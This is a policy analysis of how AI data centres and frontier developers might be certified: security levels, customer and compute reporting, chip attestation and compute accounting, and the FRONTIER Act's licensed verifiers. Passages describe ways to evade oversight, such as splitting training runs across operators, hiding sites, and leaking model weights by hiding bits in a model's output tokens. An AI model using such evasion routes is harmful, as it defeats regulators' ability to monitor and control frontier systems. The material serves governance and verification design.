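NIST used a different method and reached a similar view in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft numbered SP 800-239. It compared AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which it already has security guidance, and looked for new threats. For instance, one customer's data may remain in a shared chip's memory, where the next customer could read it. Training a model across several sites also exposes the links between them to interception. Microsoft already connects sites for this purpose over dedicated fibre, a practice that the SL5 draft might rule out.

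Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres lack established security standards. Their draft is preliminary work towards one. It covers the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to other work. NIST took comments on the draft until 25 September 2026. Its most difficult finding for certifiers is that a traditional audit captures a single moment, while an AI data centre changes constantly. Guo and Tomlinson call for automatic real-time logging and for designers to build the means of verification into the facility from the start.

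The think tank IAPS consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* and asked about the attacks that defenders neglect. The report highlights eavesdropping on a chip's power use or radio signals, tampering with equipment before installation, and smuggling out model weights through management networks or hidden channels. Independent researchers struggle to study the eavesdropping because chipmakers keep their designs secret. A certifier would face the same problem and might have to rely on the manufacturer's own claims.

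IAPS recommends writing a standard in phases, from current best practice up to defences against attacks by states. It wanted NIST's Computer Security Division to develop the standard with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the two bodies that Guo and Tomlinson come from. The Foundation for American Innovation would start from NIST SP 800-53 and add what AI requires, as the SL5 Task Force has done. The three studies compare documents and rely on expert judgement. They identify defences that the rules omit but don't measure how often real attackers succeed.

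### The export-control precedent

The United States has come closest to certifying AI data centres through its controls on chip exports. Companies need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to many countries. In September 2024 the Commerce Department opened its Validated End User programme to data centres, so that approved operators abroad could receive chips without a licence for each order. Applicants had to disclose their owners and customers, describe their physical and network security, explain how they managed supply-chain risks, and agree to visits by US officials. The main aim was to keep chips and computing power away from China and other adversaries, and protecting model weights was secondary.

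The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made approval far more valuable by limiting how many advanced chips most countries could import and letting approved operators exceed those limits. A company based in the United States or one of 18 close allies could get one approval for sites across much of the world. In return, it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in those countries and no more than 7 per cent in any other country. Companies based elsewhere could apply country by country. Approved operators also had to meet security requirements that drew on FedRAMP's strictest tier.

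In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections mostly concern quotas and country tiers, so they are little evidence of whether inspecting data centres works.

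The department promised a replacement and meanwhile went back to individual licences and agreements with particular governments. In November 2025 it authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that both met strict security and reporting requirements. So officials still impose security conditions without the rule, but they now set them for each buyer. Foreign operators have good reason to accept inspection when they cannot get the chips otherwise. Domestic data centres need no export licence, so pressure on them to accept inspection would have to come from Congress or from the government as a customer.

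### Cost, assessors and the paperwork objection

Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate the cost of SL5. Running costs could be as troublesome as construction. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and the SL5 draft would require two authorised people to be present for every repair in the secured area. Smaller operators would have to spread such costs over fewer chips.

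Delay would be expensive too. At a rent of $2 an hour for each chip, 100,000 H100s earn $4.8 million a day, so waiting three months for an inspector would cost about $430 million. Assessors could prevent most of that loss by reviewing the design during planning and inspecting the building during construction. Rebuilding a finished data centre would be much worse. The SL5 Task Force therefore wants developers to prepare the slow parts now, so that they could move to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

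Much of the benefit of better security would go to the public, which gives the government a reason to share the cost. *Special Compute Zones*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls the weak security of AI companies a market failure and proposes a federal partnership with industry to improve it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the highest security level.

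A shortage of assessors has already weakened other schemes. Mitch and colleagues report that FedRAMP fell so far behind that some agencies used cloud services it had not authorised. The office that enforces American health privacy rules, which cover more than a million organisations, at one point fell to 60 investigators. There are far fewer large AI data centres. If 50 sites each needed eight assessors for six weeks a year, about 50 full-time staff could do the work. ControlAI's much lower threshold would cover thousands of sites and require thousands of assessors. Even 50 assessors may be hard to find, since they would need to understand chip firmware, radio leakage and the methods of foreign intelligence services.

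Vetting the data centre's own staff is even harder, because private employers cannot search intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues accept that companies may need the government's help to screen people well enough for SL5.

Critics of certification also argue that it rewards good paperwork. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may tick the boxes and assume they are secure. There is some evidence for this in the payment card industry, where researchers found that some of the scanning tools used to certify companies missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Standards can also become outdated. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, did not revise its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade. Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regimes produce the best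 security, because too little data is public.

The best reply is to certify what assessors can measure or attack. An inspector can measure how fast data leaves an enclave or how much signal escapes from a rack without relying on the operator's documents. Mitch and colleagues include independent government penetration testing in the strictest of their models, and the failures in the card industry are a reason to test the scanners as well. This approach answers much of the objection at SL2 and SL3, where a certificate could record that capable people tried to steal the weights and failed. It answers less at SL5, because nobody will spend $1 billion and several years on a test attack. An SL5 certificate would mostly record that a facility matches the experts' best design, so insurers and regulators should give it less weight as proof that the design works.

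## Certifying what a data centre is used for

A data centre with an SL5 certificate could still be used to train a model that nobody should build. A second kind of certificate would cover how customers use the chips. To earn it, an operator would have to identify its largest customers, record their large jobs, report any job above a legal threshold, and refuse chips to any developer that lacks a required licence.

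Money-laundering law requires banks to check customers' identities, keep records, report suspicious transactions and block some of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar role for the companies that supply computing power. There are far fewer of these companies than banks, and each already meters what it sells. The paper leaves much of the legal detail open.

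### One training job, from order to report

When a developer asks a cloud company for 40,000 H100s for 90 days, the cloud company starts by finding out who the customer is. Very few customers place orders that large, so it can leave nearly everyone else alone. It has names, bank details and internet addresses on file, but a determined customer can fake many of these. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer's ultimate owners.

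The operator also asks what the chips are for, and refuses to provide them for a training run above the threshold unless the developer proves that it has notified the government or obtained whatever approval the law requires. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes the same check and calls it technically feasible, leaving politics aside.

Suppose the developer says it will train several small models, none of them above the threshold. The operator has to test that claim without reading the developer's code or data. It can use billing records to calculate the maximum computation possible. 40,000 chips running at 10^15 operations a second for 90 days could perform at most 3.1 × 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent of full speed they would perform about 1.2 × 10^26, so a single uninterrupted run would cross a threshold of 10^26. The developer can hardly falsify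 these records, because the operator assigned the chips and timed their use.

The operator looks at how the machines behave to tell one large run from many small ones. In a large run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, while little traffic leaves the building. Cloud companies told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often already collect such measurements to improve their service. Software can sort jobs by these patterns. Classifiers trained on a public MIT data set of more than 3,000 jobs reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs.

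That figure probably makes the method look more reliable than it is, because researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware. Ansari also points out that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Even with a 5 per cent error rate, an operator with 200 large jobs a year would misclassify ten of them, and a false alarm could lead to an investigation of an innocent customer. Heim and colleagues propose that the operator compare the classifier's result with the customer's declaration and follow up when the result is uncertain.

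If an operator's measurements suggest that a customer is doing one large training run, the operator asks the customer to explain it, as a bank would ask about an odd transfer. If the answer is unconvincing, the operator reports the customer, the number of chips, the dates and the estimated operations to the regulator, which in the United States would be an office in the Commerce Department. The regulator then investigates the customer. It might also order the operator to slow, pause or end the job, but American officials would need new legal powers to do so, and Heim and colleagues want those orders to be open to appeal. They would require automatic reports only for very large training runs. For most jobs, operators would keep their records private unless they suspected a violation.

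If the model caused harm years later, the records could show who trained it and when, which a victim might otherwise struggle to prove in court.

A customer can try to evade these checks by splitting the job between operators. Two operators supplying 20,000 chips each would both see about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Heim and colleagues reply that evasion would take more than ten operators, because each new generation of models needs roughly ten times the compute of the last and the threshold sits just above existing models. Their argument applies to a developer trying to leap a whole generation past the threshold, but not to the 40,000-chip job, which is only slightly over. To catch that job, operators would have to pool some of their records or monitor how fast each customer computes as well as the total. Splitting a run slows it down, but by less than it used to.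 Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

### Licensing the operator or the chip

ControlAI would require data centre operators to track their hardware and check their customers' identities as conditions of their compute licence. Developers would need a separate licence, and anyone building a product on a licensed model would need a third. The regulator would grant this third licence automatically if the product added no significant capability.

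Heim and colleagues mention licensing operators only as something governments might add. A licence would let the regulator impose a much heavier penalty, since an operator that supplied an unlicensed developer could presumably lose the right to run its data centre. But ControlAI's short paper does not explain how an operator would recognise an unlicensed training run, or what the operator would have to report and when. In practice, the licence would also need a procedure like the one in *Governing Through the Cloud*.

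*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes building the permission into the chips. Whoever controls the permissions, by default the company that sells the chips, would license a fixed amount of computing. Once that was used up, the chips would need a new signed permission, and the model would switch off without it. Tallinn's proposal for chips that need regular tokens uses the same idea. If each permission covered 10^24 operations, the 40,000-chip job would use about 124 of them, one every 17 hours, so a regulator could stop the run within a day without asking the operator to do anything.

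Aguirre's chips could also hold a list of the other chips they may connect to, which would limit the size of a cluster. A chip's reply to a signed message could show roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

Aguirre has a more drastic aim than Heim and colleagues, who want to help enforce whatever rules a government sets for developers. He wants hard caps on the computing that goes into any model and on how fast it runs, as a barrier to superintelligence. Developers would begin by reporting good-faith estimates every quarter and eventually attach cryptographically signed totals to each model's output.

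The main advantage of chip-based permission is that it would work in a company's own building as well as in a rented one, but it would also give somebody the power to turn off other people's computers. Aguirre concedes that within a country this looks a lot like nationalising computation, and suggests requiring signatures from several independent parties. Ansari expects many states to reject a remote switch anyway, and finds no detailed design for sharing control of it.

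They also differ on how soon it could work. Aguirre says the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version. Ansari is more cautious, with good reason. The H100 counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and users can access them through the firmware. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security circuits across each chip, using less than 1 per cent of its transistors, but it is still only a design. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them.

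### What a certifier could check

A certifier would want evidence that does not depend on the operator's word. The table runs from the least intrusive kind to the most.

| Evidence | What it can show | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power and chip counts | The most computing the site could have done | Exists |
| Job records | Who used which chips, and for how long | Records exist; methods for re-running large jobs as a check still need research |
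| Network monitoring | What passed between chips or left the building | Operators' own meters exist; devices that outsiders could trust are designs |
| Attestation by chips | What code the chips ran | Basic features exist; proof of a whole training run is a design |

Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so the 40,000-chip job would draw a steady 40 megawatts or so. An inspector cannot tell from the meter whether the chips are running a language model or a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power readings would raise false alarms.

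*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which inspectors count the chips and use cameras to confirm that none leaves, and the operator accounts for the time each chip spent working. A site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of full speed. If an auditor can verify what the chips were doing for 150 million chip-hours, the remaining 66 million are too few to hide the run. A more efficient run would need fewer chip-hours, so a careful auditor would verify well over 150 million.

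A dishonest operator or customer could falsify the job records that show what a data centre is used for. An auditor can guard against this by picking jobs at random and checking them thoroughly. Sampling the jobs is easier than checking them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that misreported one record in a thousand.

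The thorough check is harder. It requires rerunning part of the job, with the developer's code and data, on computers that both sides trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists as an open problem how to detect code and data written to fool such a test. Rival governments would also struggle to agree on a trusted cluster, but a domestic regulator could designate one.

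Network monitoring could catch work that the records omit. Baker and colleagues propose tapping the cables between chips and comparing the traffic with the declared job. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device at the data centre's boundary that would hash the data going in and out, producing short fingerprints from which nobody could reconstruct the data. The developer would keep the originals, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint. The device would also rewrite the parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, and release messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing leaks no information.

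The device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, though it would not directly prevent the training run. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the device in software but not built it, and they think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. The largest gap is in the model's own answers, where a dishonest developer could hide about a tenth of a bit in each token (a word or piece of a word). A cluster of 200,000 chips answering at full capacity could leak a one-terabyte model that way in under three days. Making the answers exactly reproducible would close most of the gap, and engineers have made progress on that.

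Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that may be usable sooner, since they think it needs only minor changes to existing equipment. Engineers would divide the site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. The groups could still answer users' questions in text but could not efficiently join a large training run, so the method would suit a data centre certified only for running finished models.

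In attestation, a chip signs a statement about its work with a secret key. Nvidia's H100 can already prove that it is running approved firmware. Developers might one day be able to prove that a run stayed below a threshold, or left out a forbidden data set, without revealing anything else. Ansari lists attestation of this kind among the mechanisms that still need research. Baker and colleagues add that a government may not trust a chip's maker, and that operators may have to replace insecure chips. Experts consulted by the UN board disagreed about whether hardware could be used for verification between states. Some thought it could reach production with two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible. Legislators would be unwise to make a certificate depend on attestation of what a run did. A certificate issued in the next year or two would have to rely on chip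 counts, job records and inspectors.

### What American law has required

Executive Order 14110 came closest to creating this kind of duty. Besides requiring reports on very large clusters and training runs, it called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models above its threshold.

The order drew its authority from two older laws. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from industry, and officials used it to require the domestic reports. For foreign customers they relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires a declared national emergency. As a result, no operator had to check an American developer's report against its own records, and the government had no explicit power to make an operator stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be dangerous.

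Early in 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including those with no interest in AI. Critics said the rules would harm privacy and American competitiveness without stopping hackers. Ansari credits the order, which lasted only fifteen months, with showing that reporting by cloud companies is operationally feasible. The order seems to show only that a government can write such duties. The cloud duty was still a proposed rule when Heim and colleagues described it, and Ansari accepts that nobody tested such reports against customers trying to evade them.

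Senator Mark Warner's legislative package of July 2026 also puts duties on data centres, but they are environmental. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), deals with tax, electricity and water. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) justifies the bill by pointing to rising costs and depleted natural resources where companies build.

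According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the disclosure rules would cover any data centre with a power demand of at least 25 megawatts, whether or not it runs AI. Operators would report their water and electricity use, backup power and some land-use details to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish them. New sites would have to report at least 180 days before opening. Fines could reach $50,000 a day for negligent failures and $100,000 for knowing ones, although the bill does not specify which federal agency would collect them. AI data centres would also lose a tax deduction on new equipment unless they earned a high green-building rating or met an equivalent standard.

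Those duties don't cover who rents the chips or what they train on them. An operator could meet every duty and earn its green rating while hosting an unlicensed training run. The package's safety duties are in a separate bill and fall on developers, who would have to give the National Security Agency access to their models before release.

The environmental reports could still help a safety regulator. A 25-megawatt site can hold about 25,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in under four months. The published list would therefore include most of the buildings worth inspecting. King & Spalding thought the bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ends.

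### Privacy, hidden sites and self-reporting

A developer may fear that details of its training runs will reach a competitor, particularly if, like Anthropic, it rents from companies that build their own models. Heim and colleagues answer that operators already hold the billing and performance data, and that the scheme gives them no access to code. They add that privacy law mainly protects individuals, whereas these customers are large companies. This is persuasive for a scheme confined to a few dozen frontier customers, but much weaker for ControlAI's licence, whose low threshold would cover sites that rent to universities and small firms.

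Foreign customers also worry because the reports would go to the American government. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with the United States.

None of these checks covers a site that its operator never declares. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer detect it. Satellites work well down to about 10,000 H100s, because a site that size needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's, and 100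 chips fit in a shipping container. A site with 10,000 chips, near the limit of detection, could train a model with 10^25 operations in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a site with up to 100,000 chips.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to trace, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the 20 million in the world would remain unaccounted for. Whistleblowers could expose some of these, and Baker and colleagues note that a whistleblower programme needs no new technology. Hidden sites seem a bigger threat to a treaty than to a domestic law. An American company concealing 40,000 chips would have to deceive its suppliers, its power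 company and its own staff, while a hostile government could make all three help hide them.

Companies that own their data centres are a more serious problem for domestic law, because they include some of the largest developers, such as Google, and would be monitoring themselves. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to in-house computing but admit that such a company has reason to misreport. They have similar doubts about close financial partners such as Microsoft and OpenAI. They suggest whistleblower schemes, rules to keep the operator's staff independent and, if necessary, direct inspection by the regulator.

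Of these options, only inspection seems adequate. It would change the scheme, because officials would have to do the checking that a cloud company does elsewhere, but there are few enough sites to make this affordable. Inspectors should start with chip deliveries and electricity bills, since outside companies hold copies of both, and should check the company's own job records before relying on them.

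The UN board warns that developers could also rent chips abroad. The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, argues that even denying data centres a tax deduction, as Warner's bill would, may drive AI investment overseas. That is weak evidence about customer checks, which would cost an operator far less than losing the deduction. Heim and colleagues respond mainly by proposing a club of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with equivalent checks, much as access to American banking depends on following money-laundering standards. Chipmakers would lose some sales, and the club would work only while its members led in making chips. The American government could start by adding customer checks to its agreements on chip sales in the Gulf, which already include security and reporting conditions.

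## Certifying the developer through independent verifiers

A developer can be badly run even if its data centre is secure and keeps accurate records. To find out whether a company tests its models properly and acts on the results, somebody has to question its staff and read its files. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), the House bill from Obernolte and Trahan, has the most detailed American plan for such checks. The government would license private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the largest developers, roughly five companies, would each have to hire one.

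An outside auditor would check each year whether those companies had followed their own published safety frameworks, while the verifier would judge whether the frameworks, governance and safeguards were good enough. A company that followed a weak framework would pass the audit but should do badly with the verifier. The verifier would also look at models that the company uses only internally, which a check at release would miss.

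### From the licence to the emergency order

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an organisation that wants to be a verifier would apply to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its application would have to describe its tests, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrections, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation prefers this approach to writing technical standards into law, because capabilities and best practices keep changing. The drawback is that licensed verifiers may apply different standards, and the developer chooses its verifier.

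The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, but the bill sets no deadline for the first licence. Once a verifier with room for a client is licensed, existing companies in the top tier would have a year to hire one. That probably means a wait of a year and a half after enactment, and if no suitable verifier applied, the duty would never begin. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

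Once hired, the verifier can ask for unredacted documents, access to systems and interviews with staff, and the developer must provide them promptly. The developer may impose security rules only if they are narrowly drawn to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. If the developer withholds anything important, the verifier must describe the gap in its report. The developer may restrict the annual auditor more tightly, by forbidding note-taking or requiring the auditor to read everything on the premises.

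The verifier decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer cannot withhold an unfavourable one. If a report arrives on 1 March and recommends stronger safeguards against misuse in biology, the developer must tell the verifier in writing by 15 March what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. By 31 March the developer must file the opinion with the Under Secretary, along with its framework and a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the verifier later decides that its conclusions no longer hold, perhaps because the model has turned out to have a new ability, it must report again within a week. The developer then has 21 days to file its response.

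An unfavourable opinion has little direct effect. The developer must describe its response, but no provision plainly obliges it to make the recommended changes, and it can release a model without a favourable opinion as long as it has a current registration with the Under Secretary. The Act therefore creates a compulsory audit, which is much weaker than a licence. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check whether the developer had made the changes, and bad publicity might also press the developer to make them.

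A developer that refuses access or misses a deadline faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. That would be substantial for the smallest company in the top tier, which would take in about $4.6 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue, however, takes in $1 million in less than eleven minutes.

If the verifier concludes that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, who can also act without a referral, may suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary can issue it without the usual warning if the danger is too close to allow one. A final order requires written findings and lasts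 90 days, after which the Secretary can renew it on new findings.

This timetable is tight for the government. A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses on day 45. The Secretary cannot issue a final order unless a provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. A missed deadline could therefore release a model that the Secretary still considers dangerous.

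An order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models that the developer trains largely on the original model's outputs. It would bind anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with the developer, which could include a data centre operator that keeps the model running. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators would risk ten years in prison. Except for constitutional challenges, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one.

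### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The verifier has to judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each. If the expected benefits are B, and each possible catastrophe i has probability pᵢ and would do harm hᵢ, a natural reading is that the model passes when

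B > p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

All the anticipated benefits count, however small, but the right-hand side includes only harms from catastrophes. A catastrophe must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have contributed by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A thousand separate frauds of $10 million each would therefore be excluded, even though they would do $10 billion of damage in total.

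A model can also pass the test while carrying risks that would be cheap to remove. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, $30 million of testing reduced the probability from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent, which was well worth the cost. But a model with $1 billion of expected benefits would pass the Act's test without that testing, because the expected harm is only $100 million. The test therefore allows more avoidable risk in more useful models. A verifier could correct for this by asking whether each further safeguard is worth its cost, though the definition does not require it.

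Putting numbers into the formula is harder still. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion might, for example, help someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American agencies use, the harm would be $10 trillion. If the probability of that harm is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes. If it is one in 100, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails. Two competent verifiers could differ by that much after studying the same test results, because they can measure how often a model refuses a dangerous question but not how likely a terrorist is to get round the refusals and then succeed in the laboratory.

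Experience so far also cannot establish that the risk of a catastrophe is low. Baker Botts notes that the incidents AI companies have disclosed so far caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. But even if 30 comparable models had each run for a year without a catastrophe, that record would be consistent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a risk of almost 10 per cent per model per year. The next model will also be more capable than the models in that record.

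Estimating the benefits is also hard. The bill does not specify whether the developer's profits count, or whether the verifier should compare the model with no model or with a similar one that a rival already sells. The second comparison would make the estimated benefits much smaller. In practice, verifiers will probably compare a developer's safeguards with good practice elsewhere and assume the benefits rather than estimate them. That seems more workable than the bill's standard, but a developer unhappy with its report could fairly object that the verifier had applied the wrong test.

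### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outside assessors do better with a narrower question. On 5 November, METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data so it could estimate how quickly the company's models were improving.

METR estimated that AI models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall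 rate of progress, and said it had not relied on observations of current models.

An outsider with access had therefore corrected an important point in a developer's published account. But the public cannot check the correction, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. That is a serious reason, given the race between developers, but the redaction also suits Anthropic commercially.

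The FRONTIER Act would probably allow similar redactions in the public copy, as trade secrets, but the Under Secretary could see the full report and the material behind it. If the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. The Act would also give a verifier a right to the access that Anthropic gave METR voluntarily. The verifier's task would still be harder than METR's, because there is little data for estimating the probability of a catastrophe, whereas a rate of improvement can be measured from past data.

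### Who pays the verifier, and who can sue it

The developer would hire its verifier and presumably pay it. The bill bans the developer and its annual auditor from having financial interests in each other, and forbids any payment to the auditor that depends on the audit's result. It has no such rules for verifiers, although they make the more important judgement, and instead requires the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this rulemaking power as narrow, but much of the verifiers' independence would depend on how well the Under Secretary used it.

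Banning payment by result would help only a little, because a verifier on a flat fee still wants the client to renew. Fathom, which supports the bill, hopes for a competitive marketplace of verifiers, but competition could easily reward leniency. The market would have about five buyers, so a verifier with two clients would lose half its income if one left. The verification provisions do not restrict a developer's freedom to replace a strict verifier with a more lenient one.

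Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to fix this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that had always chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked a sample of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less. The Under Secretary could collect fees from developers and assign verifiers in the same way, perhaps with a short amendment. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second inspector could measure the same chimney.

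Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. This complaint has some basis in the Act, whose verification provisions do not require developers to log safety decisions as they make them, although developers and verifiers must keep each report and its supporting material for five years. Verifiers will also miss things that only employees know, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no channel to report violations.

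The threat of losing its licence would push a verifier to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models the verifier has verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. A cautious verifier would protect its licence by listing every weakness it could think of, which would make the serious warnings harder to find. And the Under Secretary might hesitate to close down a verifier if the country had only two or three.

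Lawsuits would add almost nothing to these incentives. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims for loss when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed materialises. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill's definition of that term comes from the law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the verifier intentionally pursued a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious and very great risk. A verifier that had followed the Act and the Under Secretary's rules would not, as a matter of law, have committed willful misconduct.

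A company that lost $2 billion of property could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied deliberately. The bill also sets no fine for a verifier that knowingly misrepresents its findings, although the verifier would lose its licence, and the general criminal law on false statements to the government would presumably still apply. Specialist subcontractors may be worse off than the verifiers that hire them, because the bill places them under all the same obligations but gives immunity only to licensed verifiers. A small research group that ran one test might therefore be the easiest target for a lawsuit.

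#### The PIP breast implants

European courts have had to decide what a paid certifier owes the people who rely on its certificate. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and as many as 400,000 women around the world received its products. Under European law, PIP needed an approved outside body to assess its quality system before it could sell the implants. PIP chose and paid the German company TÜV Rheinland, which made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced each one in advance. TÜV never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went into liquidation, and a French court later sent its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for four years.

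With the manufacturer, PIP, bankrupt, women sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, argued that TÜV would have uncovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a product might not comply. It left national law to decide when a certifier must pay damages. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in a case brought by about 2,700 women. TÜV maintained throughout that it had done its job and that PIP had deceived it too.

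The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would have much better access than TÜV used, and they would work continually instead of visiting every year or so. The EU made a similar change in 2017, when it required certifiers of medical devices to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years. But the Act would also make verifiers harder to hold liable. Claimants like the women who won in Paris would lose, because they showed negligence and the Act would require wilful misconduct.

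There is a reasonable case for limiting the damages a verifier can owe, but the Act removes them almost entirely. A verifier with 50 staff could pay only a tiny fraction of a $10 billion loss, so unlimited liability would do little for the victims and might frighten away every qualified applicant and insurer. Holding a careless verifier liable for up to, say, ten times its annual fee would give it something to lose and leave insurers with a risk they could price. Without that liability, the developer's fee is a certain reward for leniency, and the main deterrent is the risk of losing the licence.

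### Other ways to judge and stop a model

Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act also relies on outside evaluators, but they would register with the Commerce Department instead of obtaining a licence. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the outcome, a safeguard the FRONTIER Act lacks for its verifiers. According to CNA, evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the verifier reaches its conclusion, which could be weeks earlier.

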